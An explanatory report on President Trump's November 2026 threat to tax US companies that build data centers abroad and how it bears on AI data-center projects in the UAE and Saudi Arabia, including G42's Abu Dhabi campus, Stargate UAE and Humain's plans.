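# Trump's November 2026 threat to penalize US data centers abroad and the Gulf states' AI plans

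## What did Trump threaten on 20 November 2026?

On Friday 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters at the White House that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centers in other countries. He gave no rate or start date, and said he had not yet told his own officials. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have more at stake than most countries because they are building some of the largest AI data centers outside the United States, with American partners and chips. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, leads the UAE's projects, which include a UAE–US campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts. Humain, backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, is G42's Saudi counterpart.

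### What an AI data center is, and who builds one

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips that produce AI models through a long computation called training, and then run the models for users. People in the industry call the chips' processing capacity "compute". They measure a data center by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), because power usually limits how many chips a site can hold. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

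Several companies can be involved in one data center. The owner pays for the building and holds the title. The operator runs it day to day, including its power and cooling. A tenant rents space for its own machines or compute on someone else's. A hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, often owns and operates its own sites but also rents from others. Equinix and Digital Realty make their money largely from tenants. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), a Reuters report, named both among the American developers that build and operate data centers outside the US.

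These roles matter because Trump threatened companies that "build". That word plainly covers an American company that builds its own data center abroad, but it may not cover one that rents space in a building owned by a Gulf company.

Companies have practical reasons to build abroad. Data centers close to users respond faster, which matters for time-sensitive work such as processing payments, and sending large volumes of data over long distances costs money. Commenting on the threat, Axios journalist Ina Fried pointed out that some countries also require companies to process certain data inside their borders. Companies that serve customers in those countries can't simply move that work to the United States.

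### The press conference

Trump was speaking in public for the first time since a trip to Asia, where he had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio appeared with him. Rosenberg (2026), in *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*, put the length of the news conference at nearly an hour and a half. Besides data centers, it covered many other subjects, including air traffic control, healthcare and tax incentives for the film industry.

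Trump first said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," which sounded like a ban. He then said, "If they do that, they can," as long as they paid a "tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, also reported that Trump called the idea "a breaking story" and said, "I haven't even said that to my people," adding that he was telling them now.

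Trump pointed to only one project, in Finland. He said an American company wanted to build there and his administration was not allowing it. He didn't name the company, but Google is the obvious candidate. In September it announced a €13 billion investment across four Finnish data-center sites, according to Stan (2026), *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*.

Trump cited China as his reason. He said that if data centers went into other countries, China "will take all of them". He did not explain how that would happen, and the phrase could mean two quite different things.

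The threat could reflect a worry about China's access to American AI chips. The US bans direct sales of the best ones to China, but The Express Tribune noted that Chinese companies have got around the ban by renting compute in countries that can legally import the chips. Four days before Trump's threat, the Commerce Department introduced rules to restrict that practice. Semblen's *Trump Threatens Tax on Overseas Data Centers*, a page that compares news coverage of the story, says the rules require a data center anywhere in the world to get a US license before it provides large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other embargoed territories. Reuters reported that the department also moved to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries.

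The threat could also reflect a worry about losing an industry. Trump compared data centers to chipmaking, and said that letting chipmaking go abroad had been "very destructive to our country" and was "where we started going behind". Mollman took him to be arguing that the data centers and their jobs should stay in the United States. If that was his concern, it hardly matters which foreign country hosts them.

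Trump's motive matters to the Gulf states because a government in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can answer a fear of Chinese access with security promises and inspections, but has little to offer a president who simply wants the buildings in America. His words support both readings, though the chipmaking comparison and his line "We want them to build it here" lean toward the industrial one. He also said that he and Xi had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, and Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, described him as torn between praising Xi and warning about the threat from China.

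Trump offered friendly countries no special treatment in these remarks. He said the US would join the Quad SI accelerator, a new scheme with Australia, India and Japan, only "on a limited basis". (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.) "We're keeping it in this country," he said. Finland is a NATO ally, and Australia and Japan have defense treaties with Washington, so a Gulf state could not assume that good relations alone would exempt it.

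### A ban or a tax?

News outlets described the threat differently. The New York Times wrote in its headline that Trump had threatened to "bar" companies from building abroad, while The Washington Post used the word "penalties". WDBO's *The Latest* (2026), which carried the Associated Press's live coverage, used "block" in the headline and mentioned the tax in the opening sentence. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) concluded that Trump had outlined a tax rather than a complete ban.

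That is the better reading of "If they do that, they can", but it does not fit everything he said. He spoke of stopping the project in Finland, with no option to pay and go ahead. He also promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that merely "try" to build abroad. The difference is large for a company with a half-finished site, because a ban would end the project, whereas the company may decide to pay a tax if the rate is low enough or the customers valuable enough.

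Trump gave no rate, so nobody could do that calculation. He did not say when the policy would start or which companies it would cover. He also did not address existing sites, although Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centers overseas and Oracle has built them too. The word "build" suggests new construction, but it is unclear how the policy would treat an extension of an old site or a campus that is partly open and partly under construction.

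The Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, and Trump also did not say whether he would ask Congress for the tax or try to use powers he already had. Getting it through Congress would soon be harder, because Democrats had just won control and were due to take their seats within weeks. Rosenberg reported that Trump was prepared to veto the new majority's bills, but he could not use a veto to create a tax.

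### Data centers and the midterms

Trump was asking companies to build data centers in the US just after American voters had shown strong opposition to them. Bragg, citing the election site Ballotpedia, reported that voters in 13 states had decided 53 measures on data centers through November 2026 and favored limits on development in 52 of them. Democratic challengers who campaigned on AI unseated Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. About three-quarters of voters in the election told the Associated Press that they opposed a new data center in their community. In a CNBC survey, 64% of registered voters opposed an AI data center within 10 miles of home and 13% supported one.

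The resistance had been building for some time. Fortune (2026) reported in May that cancellations of data-center projects had risen from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. It counted 188 local opposition groups in 40 states. By August the issue had reached races for governor. Fortune (2026) reported that in Nevada the Democrat Aaron Ford attacked Trump and the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, as the "biggest cheerleaders" of the state's data centers.

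None of this had slowed the spending. In May the rating agency Moody's expected the six largest US hyperscalers, which it listed as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave, to make $785 billion of capital investments in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Those companies need sites for their data centers, so a tax on foreign ones would push more construction toward the American communities that were voting against data centers.

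Trump answered that the communities should bargain, telling them to "make them pay you" and "don't shut them off". He said the builders of a project in Louisiana were paying teachers $50,000 to win approval, and that residents of another place were getting $10,000 each. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them* (Rainey, 2026) quoted him calling data centers "tremendous assets" and saying that local taxes would fall and electricity would get cheaper because the companies would build their own supply. The claim about supply has some basis. In March, according to Fortune (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon pledged to build or buy new power generation for their data centers and to pay for the infrastructure upgrades. That might protect other customers from higher bills, but it would not necessarily lower them.

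The economic case for building at home is also weaker than the size of the investment suggests. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment would add 1 percentage point to US growth in 2026, but only 0.2 points after subtracting imports, since most of the semiconductors and much of the other equipment come from abroad. A data center in Ohio still brings work for electricians and revenue for the county.

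Congress was meanwhile trying to make it easier to build in the US. On 19 November, the day before the press conference, the Republican-led Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects. Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the bill would also make data centers pay for the energy they use and for upgrades to the transmission network. Trump praised it and predicted "tremendous amounts of new building". The bill still had to pass the House, and it addressed only part of the public's complaint, because faster permits for power lines don't help people who don't want a data center next door.

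### What came after the remarks

The White House published a summary of the briefing, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), the same evening. Its full headline mentioned healthcare but not data centers. Stan found that the summary repeated the data-center remarks and that none of the White House's releases that Friday set out a policy.

The companies said little publicly about the tax. Google and Meta officials spoke to the Associated Press, but about being more open with the American communities where they want to build. The South American news agency MercoPress expected the affected companies and Congress to oppose the measure.

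The threat may have worried some investors. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas*, reported for the financial site 24/7 Wall St. that five stocks fell even though Trump had named no rate, date or company. The fall is weak evidence of that worry, because technology investors had other concerns. The new chip rules had come out the same week, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had recently lost its chief executive.

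By 22 November Semblen had gathered 40 articles and posts from 35 sources. Its timeline of the story included no order, bill or exemption to put the threat into effect. On 23 November Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, still described Trump as "looking" to ban the foreign data centers, three days after Trump had said companies could build them if they paid.

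## Why did Gulf media call the threat an opportunity, or a risk?

On 23 November MEED, a business publication that tracks construction projects across the Middle East, presented Trump's threat as a risk to the region. Three days later The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi, presented it as a possible opportunity. MEED focused on the data centers planned for the Gulf, whoever builds them, while The National focused on the Gulf's own technology companies, which could gain from the threat even if some of those data centers were never built.

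### MEED's warning

In *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), MEED editor Colin Foreman wrote that Trump's warning had added policy risk to the Gulf's planned and unfinished data-center projects, which he valued at $153 billion.

Little of that money has gone into construction. A month before the threat, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the pipeline as "almost entirely at the design stage", although the region had the land, power and capital that developers need. Companies that haven't broken ground can wait to see what Trump does, so even a vague threat could delay work without a tax following. Nearly everything in the pipeline is also new construction, which the threat most clearly covers. But a Gulf company could still take over ownership of a project before anyone signs the main contracts, which would fit The National's argument.

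Foreman's $153 billion is not an estimate of what the Gulf would lose, because American companies are only some of the builders in the region. MEED's *The GCC Data Centre Projects Market 2026*, a market report on the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), tracks more than 174 active and planned projects. It lists Amazon Web Services and Google among the important companies, along with the Emirati companies Khazna and Etisalat and China's Huawei. Estimates of the total value also vary. In the spring EnterpriseAM, a business news service, valued the regional data centers that had attracted international investors and technology companies at more than $80 billion, and noted that some estimates reached $97 billion. Those figures may differ from MEED's because they count different projects.

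MEED, owned by the British analytics company GlobalData, sells information about projects to the people who work on them, which helps explain why Foreman looked at the project pipeline. Contractors earn nothing from a postponed data center, and they have less reason to care whether its owner will be American or Emirati.

In *Tech takes centre stage*, a commentary from the first weeks of Trump's second term, Foreman (2025) had already worried that Trump was "notoriously difficult to predict". He recalled that Trump's first term had brought a diplomatic dispute between Qatar and its neighbors, the end of the nuclear deal with Iran, and the Abraham Accords, in which the UAE and Bahrain established relations with Israel.

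He was still fairly hopeful. He thought AI suited a region rich in energy and capital, and that Gulf business leaders had adjusted quickly to the new president. One of his examples was Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property company Damac, who had committed $20 billion to data centers in the United States. Trump's 2026 threat instead concerned American investment in data centers abroad.

Besides a tax, MEED has treated US restrictions on AI chips as a danger to these projects, in *AI chip restriction may slow down GCC data centre boom*.

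### The National's case for optimism

Essaid (2026) argued in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty about US policy and turmoil at Nvidia might give "regional technology companies" an edge. The National ran the piece as technology news rather than opinion. The newspaper is based in the same city as G42, one of the companies best placed to benefit if the argument is right.

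Uncertainty about the tax could help Gulf developers. Suppose a bank wants to rent compute in the Middle East from 2028. An American developer would struggle to quote a firm price for a new data center, because it doesn't know whether it will owe the tax or how large the tax will be. A Gulf developer that expects to be exempt can make a firmer offer. The bank might choose the Gulf company for that reason alone, even if Trump later dropped the idea.

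The same uncertainty would hurt a Gulf company whose project needs an American partner, as some of the largest projects do. In September the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah noted in an Arabic article, *Gulf data center projects press ahead despite war risks* (2026), that Saudi and Emirati plans also depended on international partners, including OpenAI. If OpenAI or another partner held back, a Gulf developer could have both less competition and fewer customers.

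Nvidia's troubles are a stranger reason for optimism, since Gulf companies want its chips too. Rainey explained that Trump spoke soon after the news that Nvidia processors had ended up in China despite the US ban, and after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down. These troubles could help the Gulf by making Washington stricter with rival locations. For example, companies that can't put their chips in Southeast Asia because of the new US export limits might look to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. But the news of chips reaching China could just as well make American officials more suspicious of the Gulf.

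Some of the turmoil had also passed by the time Essaid's article appeared on 26 November. *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (NPR, 2026) reported that Nvidia had reinstated Huang three days earlier. Any advantage that depended on Nvidia having no leader would have been very brief.

### What the Gulf hoped for before the threat

Writers on the Gulf had been making a case for its data centers well before 20 November, but that earlier case relied on American companies coming to the region. In September, *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), a research group in Washington, described Silicon Valley as exploring ways to move some of its demand for compute abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE as trying to capture part of it. American voters' opposition in November gave companies another reason to look overseas.

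In July 2026 the Saudi newspaper Arab News presented the Gulf states as Washington's partners. *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* argued that the US no longer valued them only for oil, shipping lanes and military bases, because they were helping to provide the physical infrastructure for AI. Its evidence included a recent Gulf tour by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which it said had made the change "unmistakable". Rubio was also at the news conference in November where Trump made his threat.

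Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?*, published before the threat, had been more cautious. It identified two American worries about the Gulf. In the short term, officials in Washington feared that China would get advanced American chips through the region. In the longer term, they feared that American companies would move there wholesale, taking jobs and giant data centers with them. The article drew a comparison with Trump's effort to bring manufacturing home and named energy as America's great weakness in AI.

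Trump's remarks could reflect either worry. If he fears losing an industry, the case for seeing the threat as an opportunity is weaker, because the more business the Gulf won at America's expense, the more reason he would have to widen the penalty.

The threat also changed what the opportunity could be. If a tax keeps American companies from building data centers in the Gulf, the region's own companies have to build them, and American companies may take part only as customers. This is compatible with AGSI's account, because a company can move its demand for compute abroad by renting from someone else.

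### The four premises of the opportunity argument

Policy uncertainty and trouble at Nvidia do not by themselves turn a tax on American companies into a gain for Gulf ones. For that, the argument needs four premises:

1. The penalty would fall on American companies that build abroad, and would spare data centers that Gulf companies own.
2. Gulf companies could build the data centers themselves and find customers for them.
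3. Gulf companies could still get advanced AI chips.
4. Investors and tenants would accept the region's security risk.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. An untaxed data center earns nothing if it has no chips or if customers are afraid to depend on it.

Essaid's headline and summary imply, without stating, that Gulf-owned sites would be exempt, since regional companies could hardly gain an edge from a tax that hit them as hard as their American competitors. Foreman's summary doesn't distinguish Gulf-owned sites from others and describes the risk as applying to the whole regional pipeline.

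The National comes closest to saying outright that Gulf companies could take over the work, since it describes them as the ones who would gain the edge. Other outlets supplied parts of the reasoning. MEED acknowledged that the region has land, power and capital, and Al-Eqtisadiah wrote that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had promoted themselves as reliable places to find land and plentiful energy. These advantages suggest that Gulf companies could build the data centers, but they would also need customers, and MEED was less sure about demand. It planned to ask a webinar audience whether the Gulf's data-center boom was "a smart bet or the next overbuilding risk". Another question on its list was whether Gulf countries were competing for the same customers, though that question was about their economies in general.

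The National also implicitly assumed a supply of chips in its headline and summary. Essaid cited Nvidia as a source of advantage, which makes sense only if the company's troubles don't stop Gulf companies from getting the chips they need. Other publications had treated that supply as uncertain. Al Majalla asked whether Gulf states could work with both American and Chinese technology companies without triggering export controls that would force them to choose.

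The Gulf press had written explicitly about security months before Trump's threat, in response to the war with Iran. EnterpriseAM reported that Iranian drones had struck Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and Bahrain and knocked out banking, transport and food-delivery services. But it concluded that global investors, hyperscalers and the developers of leading AI models were "still in", although cheap power alone was no longer enough to justify choosing the Gulf.

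Al-Eqtisadiah similarly reported in September, citing people familiar with the projects, that state-backed Emirati companies had kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war. Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, and maintained that its own plans for more than 6 gigawatts of capacity were on schedule.

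Both reports described a market in which American companies were still expected to take part. The opportunity argument depends on investors accepting the same danger even in projects that American companies might no longer help to build.

Foreman's conclusion assumes much less, only that some of the Gulf's projects rely on American companies and that those companies would hesitate while nobody knows what the tax would be. He and Essaid could both be right. Suppose an American company cancels a $10 billion data center in the Gulf and a local company builds a $4 billion one to serve some of the same customers. The region's pipeline is then $6 billion smaller, and the local company has $4 billion of assets it would not otherwise have had.

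## Which AI data centers are US and Gulf companies building in the Gulf?

In the largest joint projects between US and Gulf companies, the Gulf side often pays for the buildings. The American side supplies the chips, may help run the site, and expects to use much of the compute. Very little of the planned capacity was running by late November 2026. The UAE planned 5 gigawatts for its joint AI campus, but none was confirmed to be in use. Humain planned more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, but the latest figure for its Nvidia-based cloud was 1.1 megawatts.

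Epoch AI, a research group that tracks big AI data centers through satellite images and permits, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest one running, at 1,246 MW. The 99 sites it covers total 15.7 GW, so the UAE's campus could equal about a third of that. Epoch AI's figures are for IT power, the electricity that the computers can draw. Cooling and other equipment add 20–50%, and companies don't always make clear whether the figures they announce include it.

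### The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi

Trump attended the unveiling of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 10-square-mile site that G42 would build and then operate with several US companies. It would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. American hyperscalers could use the site to serve customers within 2,000 miles, where nearly half the world's people live. The department said the compute was only for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

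The campus was therefore meant for American tenants from the start, which fits poorly with the idea that Gulf companies would gain by taking business from American competitors.

Only the first of the campus's five gigawatts has named users. In October 2025 a G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, told a conference in Dubai that the company was "in deep discussions with other hyperscalers from the U.S." about the other four. Reuters reporter Federico Maccioni wrote at the time that security concerns about the UAE's ties to China were holding up the final deal for the campus. American chips have since arrived.

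The UAE may split the campus across several sites. In September 2026, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans because of the war with Iran. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single site, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters couldn't establish how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" but that the details were under continuous review.

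Those two accounts are compatible, since the sources expected the first gigawatt to go ahead at the original site with some added protection. For the other four gigawatts, G42 could still change the location and size of each data center, and perhaps who owns it.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the first gigawatt as Stargate UAE a week after Trump's visit. Stargate is OpenAI's program of very large data centers, which it began in the United States with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented the Abu Dhabi cluster as the first Stargate site outside the US, with 200 MW expected to go live in 2026. In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate data centers in the US.

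Six companies are involved, with very different roles:

- G42 builds the site. It also funds the construction of the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.
- OpenAI and Oracle operate the data center. OpenAI also uses the compute.
- Nvidia supplies the chips, a type called the GB300.
- Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, provides security and the connections between machines.
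- SoftBank is a partner, but mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the UAE president's official website, gave it no particular task.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) names G42 as the likely owner of the chips. If that is right, G42 is paying for most of the data center, since the chips usually cost more than the building, and OpenAI is closer to a tenant that also helps run the site. At Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner.

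Emirati organizations would use some of this compute, though they would reach it through an American company. OpenAI's agreement with the UAE covers the use of its tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transportation, and OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT available nationwide. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models.

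Reuters put the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. Epoch AI also estimates that the finished cluster would match the computing power of about 2 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, compared with 1.5 million for Colossus 2 now. It would do more computing than Colossus 2 with less power, presumably because its chips would be newer.

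#### Is any of it running?

Epoch AI's page on Stargate UAE, updated on 23 November 2026, listed the site's current power as zero, but that figure may be out of date because the latest satellite image on the page was a year old. The image showed two partly built data centers and no clear sign of work on others. Based on the pace of construction, Epoch AI estimated that both buildings, with a combined 200 MW, would be operating by December 2026.

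It reached that date by comparing them with a similar data center in Ajman, another of the seven emirates. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The Ajman project had fallen more than a year behind schedule, which makes the forecast less certain.

Khazna, the G42-backed developer responsible for the campus's infrastructure, told Bloomberg in September that it still planned to switch on the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The first buildings could therefore have opened in the last few weeks or open before the end of the year.

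Emirati diplomats have given a much higher figure. Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in July in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the campus would bring its first 500 MW online this year. The UAE Embassy's web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* has the same figure. Cooling can't explain the difference, since 200 MW of IT power would mean at most about 300 MW in total. The embassy may have counted other data centers that Khazna is building, but 200 MW is the safer figure because it comes from the company building the campus.

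Epoch AI's middle estimate for completing the remaining 800 MW, and so the full gigawatt, is January 2028. Its more optimistic estimate is the third quarter of 2027, but that required work on eight more buildings to start at the same time in December 2025.

OpenAI's commitment has also become a little less clear. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the company had cut back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries and dropped the Stargate name from newer projects, and that the Abu Dhabi campus had reportedly stopped using the name for its first phase. The name change doesn't mean that OpenAI is leaving, and the company told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. Epoch AI still lists OpenAI as the user.

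### Microsoft in the UAE

Microsoft has a deal with G42 that is separate from Stargate. In November 2025 the two companies announced another 200 MW of data-center capacity for Microsoft, which Khazna would build and operate, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft, G42 Announce Major UAE Data Centre Expansion*. The first part was due to come online by the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*, which reproduced the announcement.

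Microsoft would use the 200-megawatt expansion for Azure, its cloud business. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 megawatt UAE data center expansion*, it would run AI and "sovereign cloud" services, which keep a customer's data under a particular country's control. The users would therefore include Emirati organizations that rent from Microsoft, which in turn relies on a G42 subsidiary to run the building.

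The expansion is part of the $15.2 billion that Microsoft has committed to the UAE. Microsoft expected to have invested $7.3 billion by the end of 2025 and planned to spend another $7.9 billion from 2026 to 2029. EnterpriseAM reported that more than $5.5 billion of the $7.9 billion would go to capital expenses for AI and cloud infrastructure. Microsoft had also invested $1.5 billion in G42, the parent company of its supplier.

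It is not clear how Khazna and Microsoft divide the cost of the 200 MW. In the usual arrangement, Khazna would pay for the building, and Microsoft would pay rent and buy the machines, but the announcement doesn't rule out Microsoft paying for part of the construction.

Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft already had AI chips running in the country when it made its announcement. By November 2025, it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. The A100 is an older chip that uses up to 400 watts, so that many would draw less than 9 MW, excluding other equipment. The actual power could be lower if Microsoft used newer, more efficient chips. This is small next to a 200 MW expansion, but much of the region's planned capacity is not yet running.

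### Humain's plan for more than 6 GW

Saudi Arabia's plans consist of many agreements centered on Humain, the AI unit of the Public Investment Fund (PIF). Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* reports that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, set a target in August 2025 of 1.9 GW of new capacity by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034. Amin was then still talking to the Saudi energy minister and power companies about electricity for these sites.

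Humain has since maintained that its plan is on schedule. That is hard to check against a 2034 target, but an earlier, more specific promise gives some indication. In 2025 the company started building data centers in Riyadh and Dammam, each with an initial capacity of up to 100 MW, and Amin expected both to launch in the second quarter of 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*, which took the details from a Bloomberg report.

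In early September 2026, Humain launched a cloud service that runs on Nvidia chips. Customers can use it to develop and run AI models while keeping their data in Saudi Arabia. Its capacity was 1.1 MW, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026), and Humain planned to reach 35.1 MW by 2027.

The 1.1 MW is far below the 200 MW of capacity that the two sites were supposed to have by mid-year. However, the figure may leave out other computers that Humain runs, and a building designed for 100 MW can open with only a few racks inside. Customers were using more than 90% of the small cluster, which is encouraging for Humain, though 1.1 MW is much easier to fill than 6 GW.

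#### Nvidia's chips

Under the plans Nvidia and Humain have announced, Humain invests in the data centers and Nvidia is a supplier. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW of data centers over five years with several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips.

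In November 2025 the companies raised the number to as many as 600,000 GPUs over three years. Part of the increase was for data centers in the United States, which Humain had added to the plan, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

The newest plan is far smaller and has earlier dates. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW of capacity in Saudi Arabia (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The first phase would start in late 2026, in the fourth quarter, and larger deployments would follow from mid-2027.

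That works out at about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment. At the same rate, 600,000 GPUs would need almost 1.9 GW, which is Humain's entire target for 2030. The October plan covers less than a twentieth of the 600,000, so it is a better guide than the larger number to what Humain will be able to use in the next year or so.

The 84 MW may include the 35.1 MW that Humain wants for its cloud by 2027, so adding the two could count some capacity twice.

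Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said in October that the company remained committed to the region (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, The National), and Nvidia has not publicly retreated from any of these plans.

#### AMD, Cisco and other suppliers

Humain has avoided depending on Nvidia alone. Fortune (2025) reported a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, for 500 MW of compute over five years. Humain also agreed to use chips from Qualcomm, another American company, for 200 MW starting in 2026, and partnered with the chip startup Groq.

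The AMD project has moved furthest. On 31 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that Humain was selling compute from AMD's chips in Saudi Arabia, with network equipment from Cisco. AMD called this "production" compute, meaning that it is past the trial stage and customers can use it for real work. The announcement's highlights did not give its power capacity. The three companies planned to install up to 250 MW in the next phase, beginning in 2027.

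AMD and Cisco also have a joint venture with Humain, which aims for up to 1 GW by 2030. Partners in a joint venture share ownership of it, so AMD and Cisco could be part-owners of any data center it builds. That gives them a bigger role than Nvidia, which only supplies chips.

### The xAI project

During Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025, Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, would develop a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia with Humain. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* described it as xAI's first major computing site outside the United States. The agreement also included a network of other AI sites around the country and nationwide use of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

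At 500 MW, this would be one of the biggest American AI projects in the Gulf, but its basic terms are still vague. The companies signed a framework agreement, which sets out their intentions and leaves details to later contracts. In their announcement, they didn't say where the first data center would be, according to the data-center directory Baxtel. The deal included investment in the site, but it is unclear how much each company would invest or which of them would own it.

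xAI probably needs the compute to run Grok for Saudi customers and could also use it to train models. Humain planned to add Grok to its platform for running AI agents, so it would also benefit from having the service nearby.

A year later, the data center was still a future project. Hancock wrote in Fortune on 18 November 2026 that it "will be powered by" Nvidia's chips. It belongs with the announced projects until xAI or Humain identifies a site where work has begun.

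Humain's agreements may overlap, so adding up their capacities could overstate its plans. xAI's 500 MW data center would use Nvidia chips, so it might account for some or all of the 500 MW in Nvidia's original agreement. Counted separately, those two agreements, the 1 GW joint venture with AMD and Cisco, and Qualcomm's 200 MW come to 2.2 GW, more than Humain's target for 2030. If the xAI and Nvidia agreements overlapped completely, the total would be 1.7 GW, which is within the target. Several of these figures are also upper limits.

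### Amazon and Microsoft in Saudi Arabia

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also has an agreement with Humain. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) announced a deal for both Nvidia's equipment and AI chips that Amazon designs itself.

Around the beginning of September 2026, Amazon said it would provide up to 50 MW by 2028 in its first AI zone in Saudi Arabia, as part of an expanded partnership, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. This initial capacity is modest. Amazon would rent the compute to customers itself, a more direct role than AMD or Nvidia has, though it could still put its machines in someone else's building.

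Microsoft is opening a cloud region, a group of data centers that customers can select as one location, in eastern Saudi Arabia. It confirmed in September that customers would be able to use the region from November 2026. A cloud region handles ordinary business software and data storage as well as AI, so it isn't directly comparable with a site such as Stargate UAE. Saudi organizations that want Microsoft's services nearby may care more about it than about a larger data center that trains models for an American company.

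### DataVolt's campus on the Red Sea

DataVolt, a Saudi company that develops and operates data centers, is building a large campus without a prominent American partner. The site is in Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast that is part of NEOM, the kingdom's huge planned development in the northwest. The first phase would have 360 MW of capacity.

Humain joined the project in August 2026. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) announced that the two Saudi companies would develop a data center together and that construction had begun on 100 MW of its first phase. The rest of the 360 MW is still only planned.

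Of the large projects, this is the closest to what Essaid seemed to have in mind, a data center that regional companies build themselves. But it doesn't show that they can do without American companies, because Humain gets its most important chips from Nvidia and AMD, and neither Saudi company has named the customers who will use the 100 MW.

### American data centers in Bahrain

Bahrain is a smaller market, but Amazon was running data centers there before the current rush to build for AI. Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the UAE serve general cloud customers and are the clearest cases of an American hyperscaler running its own data centers in the Gulf. In September, Amazon's regional cloud services were still disrupted by the Iranian attacks.

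Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the UAE differ from G42's Abu Dhabi campus in purpose as well as size. Amazon put its sites there to serve customers in the region, while G42 designed its campus to sell compute to American companies that could use it to reach half the world.

### How much power is running?

The confirmed total is tiny compared with the plans. Humain's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 MW in September. Humain's AMD systems and Microsoft's AI chips in the UAE were also running, but there are no published figures for their power. Even a generous estimate for both would leave the total far below the 200 MW that Khazna hoped to switch on in Abu Dhabi by the end of the year.

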